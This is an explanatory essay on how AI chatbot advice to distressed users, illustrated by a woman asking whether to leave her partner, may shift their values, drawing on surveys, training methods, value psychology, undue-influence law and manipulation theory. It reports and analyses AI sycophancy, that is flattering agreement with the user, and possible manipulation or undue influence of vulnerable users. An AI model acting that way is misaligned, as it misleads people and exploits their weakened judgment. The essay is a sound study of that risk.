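# How AI advice in emotionally vulnerable conversations influences people's values, and how to measure it

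## Who asks AI for personal advice, and how the systems that answer are made

AI chatbots are programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use them mostly to look things up and get work done, but many also ask them for advice about break-ups, family conflicts, grief and loneliness. Researchers have begun to study whether the replies change what those people decide, or even what they care about.

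Suppose Dana has lived with her partner, Chris, for six years. One evening he cancels a weekend with her parents for the second time, because of work, and they quarrel. At midnight, still crying, she tells a chatbot that Chris never puts her first and asks whether she should leave him. The chatbot, which has only her account of the quarrel, might reply that she deserves a partner who shows up for her, and that walking away can be an act of self-respect. It might instead reply that six years together are worth a calmer talk in the morning. Dana could find either reply kind and sensible, but the first gives more weight to her independence and the second to loyalty.

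### General chatbots and companion apps

Dana might be using a general chatbot meant to help with almost any task, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Or she might be using a companion app, whose chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. A well-known example is Replika, where each user creates a character and keeps returning to it.

In practice, users don't always keep assistants and companions separate. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. She told Tait that she had not set out to find a companion and that "it just kind of happened."

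The most careful recent figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half of the adults (49%) used chatbots. One in ten adults, or a fifth of chatbot users, turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% of adults did so for companionship. Younger people are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, and Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives the breakdown by age.

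There is much less data on companion apps. Pew asked about Character.ai, where people talk with invented characters, and found that 3% of adults used it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. It did not ask what people wanted from each product. Still, if 10% of adults seek emotional support from a chatbot and only 3% use Character.ai for anything, most support-seeking probably happens on general chatbots. Other companion apps, which Pew did not ask about, could change this conclusion somewhat.

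A second American survey produced a far higher figure. In May 2026, researchers at Elon University found that 27% of internet-using adults turn to AI for social, emotional and personal purposes (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Of these users, 31% consider their chatbot a friend. Many also consult it on large decisions about health and lifestyle (67%), finances (41%), career or education (39%) and family issues (31%), according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

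Some evidence suggests that people act on the personal advice AI gives them. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reports a survey of 1,110 young South Korean job seekers by the recruitment service Catch. Seventy per cent had confided a worry to an AI system, and 76% of those had acted on its advice. Asked whom they turn to first with a problem, 26% named AI, behind friends (31%) but ahead of family (18%) and romantic partners (13%). The respondents were users of one job site at an anxious time of life, so the results are weak evidence about South Koreans in general. "Acted on its advice" could also mean anything from rewriting a CV to ending an engagement.

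### Why the counts disagree

Pew's 10% and Elon's 27% come from surveys in the same country, three months apart. Most of the gap is probably due to wording. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice". Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* describes a broader category that includes entertainment, relationship advice, romantic conversations and connection, so it also counts people who chat with a bot for fun. Elon's term "companion" also has little to do with companion apps. Newsday, describing the same poll, names ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of the products these people use.

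Counts of conversations vary even more than counts of people. Guyot's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (2026), an article on a French technology site, put life advice at nearly 15% of ChatGPT conversations. According to Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), that number comes from an internal OpenAI document, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships with other people. That would make relationship advice about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations. But The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported that a study OpenAI published in September 2025 put advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, at only 1.9%.

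A broader definition of advice cannot fully explain that difference, because the 7% and the 1.9% both cover only relationships. The counting method also matters. In the published study, a language model gave each user message a single label. OpenAI still uses the same labelling instructions for its regular public data, according to files examined in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose Dana asks whether to leave Chris and then asks for help wording a text to him. Her first message counts as relationships, but her second counts as writing, because that category includes "personal writing or communication". A count of whole conversations would probably put both messages under life advice. Real growth between 2025 and late 2026 may also account for some of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because the definitions behind the 15%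 are in an internal document.

The "practical guidance" category in OpenAI's public data covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions, according to Rijo. It includes questions about how to fix a tap but not Dana's question about leaving Chris, so it doesn't measure how often people ask for personal advice. The category made up 28.1% of consumer messages in September 2026 and has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. The data leave out people who have opted out of having their conversations used for training. If those people have more private conversations, which seems plausible, the figures for personal topics are too low.

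Estimates of how common health questions are depend on what counts as a health conversation and on whether conversations or people are counted. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of Americans, from July 2025 to June 2026, including 3.4 million from adults. When a classifier picked one main subject per conversation, health accounted for 10.2%. When it checked every conversation for health content and included emotional support, the share rose to 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of that 22%, or a little over 4% of all conversations. Among the panel's members, 49% had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject.

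Surveys can also mislead because people may not notice how they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who treat AI as an authority on subjective personal questions, letting it make a judgment ("is this relationship right for me?") or a decision for them. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The study also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. The volunteers were often unaware of how much they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. The group was small, but the finding is a reason to suspect that survey figures like Pew's 10% are too low.

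For judging influence, Pew's figure is the best guide to how many people seek emotional support or advice from AI, at least in the United States. The share of conversations is less certain, somewhere between 2% and 15% depending on what one counts. Even 2% is a great many conversations for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic has also studied personal guidance conversations with Claude.

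### How a chatbot is made

The chatbot's reply to Dana comes from several stages of training, not from an engineer deciding what it should tell her, and each stage can skew the reply.

**Pretraining** starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and an enormous collection of text from websites, books and forums. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens.

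The result is a large language model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. Given Dana's message, it might add more complaints about Chris, or a series of comments from strangers telling her to leave, because online text often continues that way. Attitudes to love and duty that are common in the training text are likely to appear in the output.

In the next stage, **fine-tuning**, the engineers gather examples of good conversations, written by people or other AI models, and train the network further on them. The network still learns to predict the next word, but the text now shows an assistant responding helpfully to a user. This stage gives the chatbot most of its manner. If the assistant in the examples first acknowledges the user's distress and then lays out options, the chatbot will tend to do the same in its reply to Dana.

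**The preference model.** Examples cannot cover every situation, so companies also collect comparisons. A rater, usually a paid worker, sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many such choices the engineers train a preference model, a second model that predicts which reply people prefer. It gives each reply a score, written r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a prediction:

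probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If "you deserve better" scores 2 and "talk in the morning" scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is about 73%. The engineers then use the scores as a reward. The chatbot produces many replies, the preference model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version stops the chatbot from settling on strange replies that the preference model scores too highly. Some companies also reward approval from users, such as a thumbs-up.

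The rater is not part of the quarrel, spends perhaps a few minutes comparing the answers, and never learns whether Dana left Chris or whether Dana was glad of it a year later. The score measures how good the advice looks when the rater reads it, and nothing in this stage measures how the advice turned out.

**Written principles.** Companies also write down how they want the chatbot to behave, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. One principle might be that the chatbot should not urge someone to end a relationship after hearing only one side of the story. To train the chatbot to follow it, engineers can have an AI model grade replies against the principle and use the grades as a further reward, or have the model rewrite poor replies and fine-tune the chatbot on the better versions. How much this helps Dana depends on how the grading model applies a general principle to her particular message.

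After training, whoever builds the product can add standing instructions that the user does not see. A companion app may run on the same kind of model as a general chatbot, but with a stored memory of past conversations and instructions to play an affectionate character. Two products that share a model can therefore give Dana quite different advice.

Research on these systems frequently discusses sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. A reply telling Dana that Chris is plainly a selfish man would be sycophantic, because two cancelled weekends do not establish that. If she had written that Chris hit her, a reply supporting her wish to leave would be warranted and therefore not be sycophantic. Guyot reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their assistants can worsen a conflict by giving advice that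 is too categorical.

### Two questions

Usage figures cannot show whether the advice changes what people value or decide, or how long any change lasts. If people who consult chatbots leave their partners more often than other people do, the advice may be the cause, or people already close to leaving may be more likely to ask for it. Users' own impressions are also insufficient. In Pew's survey, 72% of chatbot users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, and the rest split almost evenly, but people whose priorities have slowly changed may not notice.

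The usual remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. Researchers might recruit several hundred people with a problem like Dana's and randomly assign each to discuss it with a chatbot or write about it alone. Afterwards, everyone rates the importance of loyalty from 0 to 100. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If the chatbot group averages 55, the writing group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20, d is 5/20, or 0.25. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.25 is hard to see in any one person, because someone picked at random from the writing group would rate loyalty higher than someone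 picked at random from the chatbot group only about 57% of the time.

The other question is when such a change would be wrong, and we can't answer it with a trial alone. Dana asked for advice, and advice that could never change anyone's mind would be useless. If she left because the reply helped her see that she had been ignoring her own wishes for years, and she still holds that view long after the quarrel, it is hard to see what anyone could object to. There is a good deal to object to if she made the same choice because she was exhausted at midnight and the chatbot kept telling her she was right.

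## What it means for a person's values to change

If Dana leaves Chris the morning after the quarrel, that alone does not show that her values changed. She may have valued independence over loyalty for years and only now acted on it. She may also have left because she was still furious, or because the chatbot convinced her that Chris was lying about work.

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. A value shift is a change in the relative importance of these goals caused by some influence, such as a chatbot's advice. It may last an hour or a decade. A person can change in several other ways without reordering these goals.

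| What changes | How it might look in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Mood | She sleeps, and by morning the anger has gone. She still thinks Chris cancels too often and still plans to tell him so. |
| Factual belief | She learns that Chris's manager really did call him in. She is just as upset, and wants the same things from a partner. |
| Attitude to one issue | She goes off the idea of spending whole weekends with parents. She thinks no differently about Chris or about family. |
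| Moral verdict | She concludes that cancelling was selfish and not just thoughtless. She stays, and loyalty matters to her as much as before. |
| Decision | She was evenly torn and comes down on the side of leaving. Her reasons weigh what they weighed yesterday. |
| Habit of asking for advice | She starts consulting the chatbot after every quarrel, though it only repeats what she already thinks. |
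| Value | Independence comes to matter more to her than loyalty, at work and with her parents as well as with Chris. She has not yet decided anything about him. |

Attitudes are the easiest of these to confuse with values. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach described an attitude as a set of beliefs about one specific object or situation, and a value as a general standard that applies across all objects and situations. He thought a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values determine many or all of the attitudes. If he was right, a shift in one value can affect choices that Dana never discussed with the chatbot, such as whether to take a job near her parents two years later. Adopting the chatbot's judgment of one person affects fewer choices, because Dana can accept that Chris was selfish without caring any less about loyalty. Researchers who study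 chat logs nevertheless classify some cases like this as "inauthentic value judgment".

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's original theory had ten values. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided them into nineteen and arranged them in a circle. Values that a person can pursue in the same act stand close together, and values that tend to conflict stand far apart. Defying an authority, for instance, fits with self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Sixteen of the values fall into four larger groups:

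- Openness to change: freedom of thought, freedom of action, and stimulation.
- Self-enhancement: achievement, power over people, and power through money and other resources.
- Conservation: personal security, the security of society, tradition, keeping to rules, and not upsetting people.
- Self-transcendence: caring for the people close to you, being someone they can rely on, equality and justice for all, tolerance, and protecting nature.

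Of the other three, hedonism lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement, "face" (protecting one's public image) between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

On the circle, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The circle also divides into values with a personal focus, which concern outcomes for oneself, and values with a social focus, which concern outcomes for other people or institutions. Openness to change and self-enhancement have a personal focus, while self-transcendence and conservation (except personal security) have a social focus.

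Dana's independence is freedom of action, and her loyalty mostly means being someone Chris can rely on. The first value is personal and the second is social, but they are not opposites. Freedom of action conflicts more sharply with following rules than with being reliable. So a reply that strengthens Dana's independence won't necessarily make her less caring, though it may make her less willing to do what people expect of her.

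Schwartz and colleagues also suggest that growth values, such as tolerance and freedom of thought, motivate people more when they are not anxious, while security and conformity serve to protect people against anxiety. If so, Dana's distress may affect which values guide her before the chatbot replies.

Schwartz and his colleagues tested the theory on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them students. The answers supported distinguishing nineteen values and mostly matched the order the theory predicted. Researchers could choose a different number, though. Schwartz has compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which we can divide as finely as we like.

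Values also change in the pattern the circle describes. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (Bardi et al., 2009) reports four studies that followed the same people over time. When one value became more important to people, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. A researcher who asked Dana only about independence would therefore miss part of any shift.

### The lasting order and the priorities of the moment

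*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "value traits", how important a value is to someone in general, from "value states", how important it is during a particular activity. Seven times a day for a week, the researchers asked 374 people what they had just been doing and how much each of nine values had mattered while they did it. Someone who values loyalty does not act on it all day, because something in the situation has to activate it. A midnight quarrel may activate values that the same person hardly thinks about on an ordinary afternoon.

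The general order of a person's values changes slowly. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people and correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.61. It was lowest among Millennials, the youngest group, at 0.48, and highest among Baby-boomers, at 0.64.

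Those figures probably exaggerate how much people changed. Leijen and colleagues also checked, for each value separately, whether people who rated it higher than others did in one year still did so later. The correlation between earlier and later ratings averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Since it fell so little over the eleven additional years, much of the apparent change must come from imprecision in the questionnaire or day-to-day fluctuation.

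*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,875 Australians over two years and found that the values most important to people were also the most stable. Advice may therefore more easily change values that people hold only moderately, although a value that is stable in ordinary life does not necessarily resist persuasion.

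A brief shift in values can still matter a great deal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the values active at the moment of a choice predict it best. If Dana puts independence first for just an hour, that is long enough to text Chris to end the relationship.

### Deliberate value change before chatbots

Rokeach developed a single-session method for changing people's values, called self-confrontation. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes how it worked at Michigan State University. Students ranked eighteen values and then saw the average ranking of 298 fellow students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter remarked that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The students then saw a table showing that civil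 rights activists ranked equality above freedom, while opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low. Rokeach expected that students who thought of themselves as fair-minded, but had put equality near the bottom, would feel dissatisfied with themselves and reconsider.

A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach retested both groups after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. The students who went through the session generally ranked freedom and equality higher than they had before, while the control group did not. The treated students were also more likely to take actions such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

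McLellan then ran his own experiment on 300 students to see which parts of the session mattered. When he left out either the other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation, he found no significant change in either value four weeks later. A chatbot can supply both parts in one sentence by telling Dana that she puts up with more than most people would and what that means about her.

Other researchers also found lasting effects. Hollen used a persuasive message to raise the importance people gave to "a world of beauty", and a month later it had risen slightly further. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban had found that successful dieters value wisdom more than happiness, so in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss* (1988) they adapted Rokeach's method for dieters. They randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation, group discussion or no treatment, and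 the self-confrontation group lost more weight. In a review, *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Grube and colleagues (1994) found support for long-term change but left open how the method produces it.

Research based on Schwartz's theory gives less information about how long changes last. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, mostly on university students, and found small to medium effects on average. Only two of the experiments could show whether the change lasted. In one, reported in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), a 30-minute set of exercises made students value helping others more, and the effect lasted at least four weeks. Russo and colleagues put the effect at d = 0.43 after four weeks, in a sample of only 58. In the other, people imagined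 how they would feel if they fulfilled each value. Three months later, only three values were still higher, and Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at the time had reinforced two of them. They also warn that failed experiments often go unpublished, so the real effects may be smaller.

In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin propose that a single event usually changes people's values only temporarily, because people return to their usual lives, where their old values still shape what they notice and do. The change lasts if similar events keep pushing their values in the same direction, or if one event prompts a great deal of thought. Bardi and Goodwin also expect people to resist open attempts at persuasion, because people see their values as part of who they are. If this is right, one midnight reply is unlikely to change Dana's values permanently, but a companion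 app that gives the same kind of advice after every quarrel might. This is still mostly theory, because few of the experiments repeated their treatment.

### Cases that strain the definition

Advice can clarify a person's values without changing them. Suppose the chatbot asks Dana what she would miss about living alone, and she realises that she has always wanted more time to herself than Chris does. If independence mattered just as much to her the day before, her values haven't changed. But she may not be able to tell. Bardi and Goodwin note that people who talk themselves into a new priority "realize" that they held it all along. Asking for reasons can itself change values. In some of the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, people rated a value as more important after writing down reasons for or against it. A chatbot that only asks open questions could therefore still change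 Dana's values, and the surest way to find out is to measure them before and after the conversation.

Advice can change a person's choice by changing what they believe, without changing their values. Suppose Dana is thinking of leaving Chris because she believes he invented a work emergency, and the chatbot points out that the message she pasted in came from his manager. If she then stays, she has corrected a belief, and her values are the same as before. They would also be the same if the chatbot wrongly convinced her that partners who cancel twice usually leave within a year, and she left first. Because advice can lead someone to a bad decision in this way, a study that looked only for value shifts would miss some of the harm. But a new belief can also lead to a change in values. If Dana comes to believe that people who put their partner first always regret it, she will probably soon care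 less about loyalty.

**Transformative experience.** In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child. We normally decide by imagining the outcomes and choosing the one we would like best. But people cannot know what being a parent is like for them until they are parents, and by then they may care about different things. It is therefore unclear whether they should go by the preferences they have now or the ones they will have later. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. Critics reply that we can learn a good deal from people who have already made the choice.

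There is some evidence that events change people in this way. Bardi and Goodwin describe a two-year Australian study in which people who went through more life-changing events also changed their values more. If Dana leaves and lives alone for two years, she may well come to value independence more. The chatbot would then have influenced her values indirectly, through her decision to leave. To separate this from any direct effect of the conversation, researchers would need to measure her values soon after the conversation but before she acts, and again much later.

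Philosophers use the term **adaptive preferences** for preferences that people have cut down to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Bardi and Goodwin write that people similarly tend to downgrade values they cannot pursue. Security is an exception, because people who lack it want it more.

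If Chris has complained for years whenever Dana saw friends without him, and she now says independence isn't important to her, a chatbot that avoids changing her values would leave the effects of those years in place. A chatbot that encouraged her independence would change her values, quite possibly for the better. But many people put a partner first because they want to, and a chatbot that has read only a few paragraphs from Dana cannot easily tell whether she is one of them. Elster thought it counted in a preference's favour if the person was free to act otherwise. The chatbot could at least ask Dana what she would want if nobody minded.

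### Whether later approval settles the matter

One way to evaluate a value shift is to let the person whose values changed judge it. On this view, only changes that people do not endorse are bad. Friends, novels and therapists all change what people care about, usually without anyone objecting. Manipulation seems wrong because it replaces a person's priorities with someone else's. Suppose Dana is rested, knows exactly how the conversation went, and is glad that she cares more about independence. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement. Anyone who then insisted that the chatbot had wronged her would be overruling her about her own life.

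But the conversation may have produced Dana's approval along with her new values. She now judges the change by standards that the change gave her. People can readily come to support a view that someone else has planted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered participants' answers to questions about political issues, then asked them to confirm the altered answers or argue for them. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. Their attitudes were still shifted a week later, considerably more so among those who had given arguments. The study concerned attitudes, which are probably easier to change than values, but Dana could well spend an hour telling a chatbot why independence matters and persuade herself.

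A defender of the endorsement view can answer that those participants did not know what had happened to them, whereas reflective endorsement requires Dana to know. This answer helps with secret influence, but it helps less if Dana knows that the chatbot repeated itself for an hour and, having come to agree with it, sees nothing wrong with that. We could instead ask whether she would have approved beforehand, but that would rule out some good changes. If years with Chris had narrowed her values, the earlier Dana might have refused a change that she later had reason to welcome.

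An experiment could test how well people's approval of a change in their values indicates that the change was good. Researchers would randomly assign people to advice that favours independence or advice that favours loyalty, explain afterwards what they had done, and ask whether each person was content with the result. If nearly everyone approved whichever advice they received, approval would be weak evidence that a change was good. Objections would be more informative, because a person who rejects a change after learning what caused it is going against the advice's influence. Dana's regret would therefore be stronger evidence that something went wrong than her approval would be that nothing did.

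## Emotional vulnerability and undue influence

Dana was crying and it was late, which may matter as much as anything the chatbot wrote. Research ethicists have long argued about what makes a person vulnerable, and judges and philosophers have long argued about when it is wrong to influence such a person.

### Labels and layers

Ethics committees, which decide whether a study on human volunteers may go ahead, have often used a list of vulnerable groups, such as children, prisoners and psychiatric patients. A list is quick to apply, but according to *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which examines the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, relying on one can lead committees to apply it mechanically and overlook other sources of vulnerability. Labeling a whole group as vulnerable also obscures the differences between its members.

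The philosopher Florencia Luna prefers to describe vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose one at a time. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example, in which a woman becomes vulnerable by living in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, not simply by being a woman. She is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. A layer raises the risk of harm in a particular setting, but harm occurs only when something triggers it, as *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains.

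Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds classify vulnerability by its source. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* summarizes their categories: inherent vulnerability comes from having a human body, situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, and pathogenic vulnerability can come from the help a person receives.

Treating vulnerability as layers suits conversations with chatbots better than labeling whole groups as vulnerable. No list of vulnerable groups would include Dana, a healthy adult with a job who will probably be fine on Wednesday. But we can call her conversation emotionally vulnerable if distress, loss, conflict or isolation makes her less able to weigh advice, or more dependent on whoever gives it.

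A man whose wife died a month ago asks a chatbot whether to sell the house. He sleeps badly, he has never handled the family's money, and the person he would have asked is his wife. His sleep may recover in weeks, and a friend who understands mortgages could help with the money in an afternoon, but nobody can replace his wife's advice. A quarrel or break-up also removes the usual adviser, since someone deciding whether to leave a partner can hardly ask that partner for advice.

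Isolation can make a person vulnerable even when they reason well, because they may have nobody to check the advice with. If a companion app relieves a man's loneliness so well that he stops phoning his brother, the help has made him more vulnerable, and this added vulnerability would be a pathogenic layer.

In an acute crisis, the right response may be to steer the person more. If a woman writes that she is thinking of killing herself tonight, a chatbot that keeps urging her to call a crisis line is pushing against her present wishes, but hardly anyone would object.

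*The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* reports the complaint that the concept only points to problems we already have names for, such as harm and invalid consent. That may be true, but the concept is still useful if people would otherwise miss those problems. A more practical worry is paternalism, since treating every crying adult as unfit to decide would be insulting and often wrong. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities* recommends that researchers also strengthen people's ability to cope. A chatbot could do something similar by asking Dana which friend she might call in the morning.

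### Whether distress makes people easier to persuade

It seems obvious that upset people are easier to talk into things. Experiments support this for some emotions and contradict it for others.

Anxiety has the clearest effect on advice-taking. In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (2012), Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer found that anxious people sought and followed advice more than people in a neutral mood, apparently because they were less self-confident. They were also worse at telling good advice from bad, and failed to discount advisers who had a conflict of interest. Other unpleasant emotions did not have the same effect on advice-taking. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so this result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

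Sadness can make people harder to persuade with weak arguments. Bless, Bohner and colleagues asked students to recall a happy or a sad event and then played them a persuasive message (*Mood and Persuasion*, 1990). Strong and weak arguments persuaded the happy students about equally, but only strong arguments persuaded the sad ones. How much people use advice also seems to depend on whether their emotion is directed at themselves or at someone else. De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti found that people angry at someone else used advice less than grateful people did, while people ashamed of themselves used it more than proud people did (*Emotions in Advice Taking*, 2014).

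Rejection and lack of sleep both seem to make people more compliant. Williams, Cheung and Choi (*Cyberostracism*, 2000) excluded some participants from an online ball-tossing game, and those participants then went along more often with a new group's wrong answers. Frenda and colleagues (*Sleep Deprivation and False Confessions*, 2016) falsely accused 88 people of pressing a forbidden key and asked them to sign a confession. Half of those who had stayed up all night signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept.

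A popular explanation for such results is "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, so a tired person gives in. There is reason to doubt that an hour of argument drains Dana's willpower in this way. When 23 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people in 2016, a tiring task had almost no effect on self-control afterwards (d = 0.04), although they did not test resistance to advice.

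None of these experiments studied people in the first weeks of grief or the middle of a break-up, and little was at stake in most of them. They do show that "distressed" is too broad a category. If Dana is furious with Chris, she may reject a suggestion to talk to him calmly but might welcome one that fits her anger. If she blames herself for the quarrel, she may accept either.

### Undue influence in law

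English judges have ruled on abuses of trust for more than two centuries. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. Each wife later said she had signed under her husband's undue influence.

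Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, wrote that a court must look at how the person came to intend to sign. Influence is undue when the consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise definition was impossible, because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

Undue influence is sometimes open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In other cases, one person takes unfair advantage of another's trust or dependence, perhaps without any visible persuasion. In the second kind of case, the claimant usually has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for explanation. If she proves both and the other party cannot explain the transaction, the court will normally infer undue influence.

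The rule applies only to transactions that call for explanation. Lord Nicholls pointed out that without this limit, courts would have to presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present. He contrasted such presents with the gift in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman gave away almost all her property. The judge in that case had asked whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives.

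Courts presume the influence itself in a few relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, so the client or patient need not prove that she trusted the adviser. They do not presume it between husband and wife, or between a chatbot and its user.

Some details of the ruling are directly relevant to AI advice. The doctrine covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person even without trust. It can also apply to a transaction that isn't a bad one, though people rarely sue over good ones. Understanding the transaction is not a complete defence, because someone may take independent advice, know exactly what she is signing, and still be acting under another person's influence. By the same reasoning, a notice that the chatbot is an AI and can make mistakes would not settle whether Dana's choice was free.

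The doctrine of undue influence covers gifts and contracts, not break-ups, but its central question of how a person came to form an intention applies just as well to a decision to leave a partner.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

The legal test identifies suspicious cases but not what happens in the person's mind, which philosophers of manipulation have tried to explain. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how their targets make decisions. One of their examples is Facebook letting advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless".

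The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that people commonly describe nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, even though they are hard to miss. If a chatbot told Dana for an hour that she would be weak to stay, she would notice the pressure.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, fear should be in proportion to the danger, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The definition does not require secrecy. It covers a guilt trip, which produces more guilt than the situation deserves, but it fits nagging less well, because a nagged parent may see everything accurately and give in anyway. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to say that such pressure works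 when people act against their better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. Critics are not yet convinced that all pressure works that way.

Noggle's definition is practical for studying chatbots because a researcher can look for inflated fears and lopsided attention in a transcript without knowing what the user noticed at the time.

Other kinds of influence differ from manipulation, though the borders are not sharp:

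- **Persuasion** gives Dana reasons she can assess for herself, such as that Chris has cancelled only twice in six years. It can appeal to her feelings too, provided they fit the facts.
- **Coercion** makes every alternative unacceptable, usually by a threat. A chatbot that only gives advice can rarely do this.
- **Nudging** changes how options appear without removing any. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate will probably get more agreement than one who mentions a 10% death rate. A chatbot nudges when it lists "talk to him" first.
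- **Deception** creates a false belief, for example that partners who cancel twice usually leave within a year. Manipulators often deceive, but they can also work entirely with true statements.

Defenders of nudging say that choosing the order of options on purpose cannot be manipulative, because some option has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to this reasoning. Passengers on a crowded subway train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

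Undue influence here means exploiting a person's trust or weakened judgment so that the resulting choice is not properly their own. It only partly overlaps with manipulation. A stranger can manipulate someone who doesn't particularly trust him, and a trusted adviser may exert undue influence without manipulative tactics because the other person is ready to agree to whatever he proposes.

### Whether a chatbot can exert undue influence

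Put together, the legal and philosophical accounts support an argument with four premises:

1. The user trusts the chatbot to advise her in her own interest.
2. Distress has weakened her judgment, or isolation has left her with nobody else to ask.
3. An interest other than hers shapes the advice.
4. The way the conversation went explains her choice better than her reasons do.

If all four hold, her choice is the product of undue influence.

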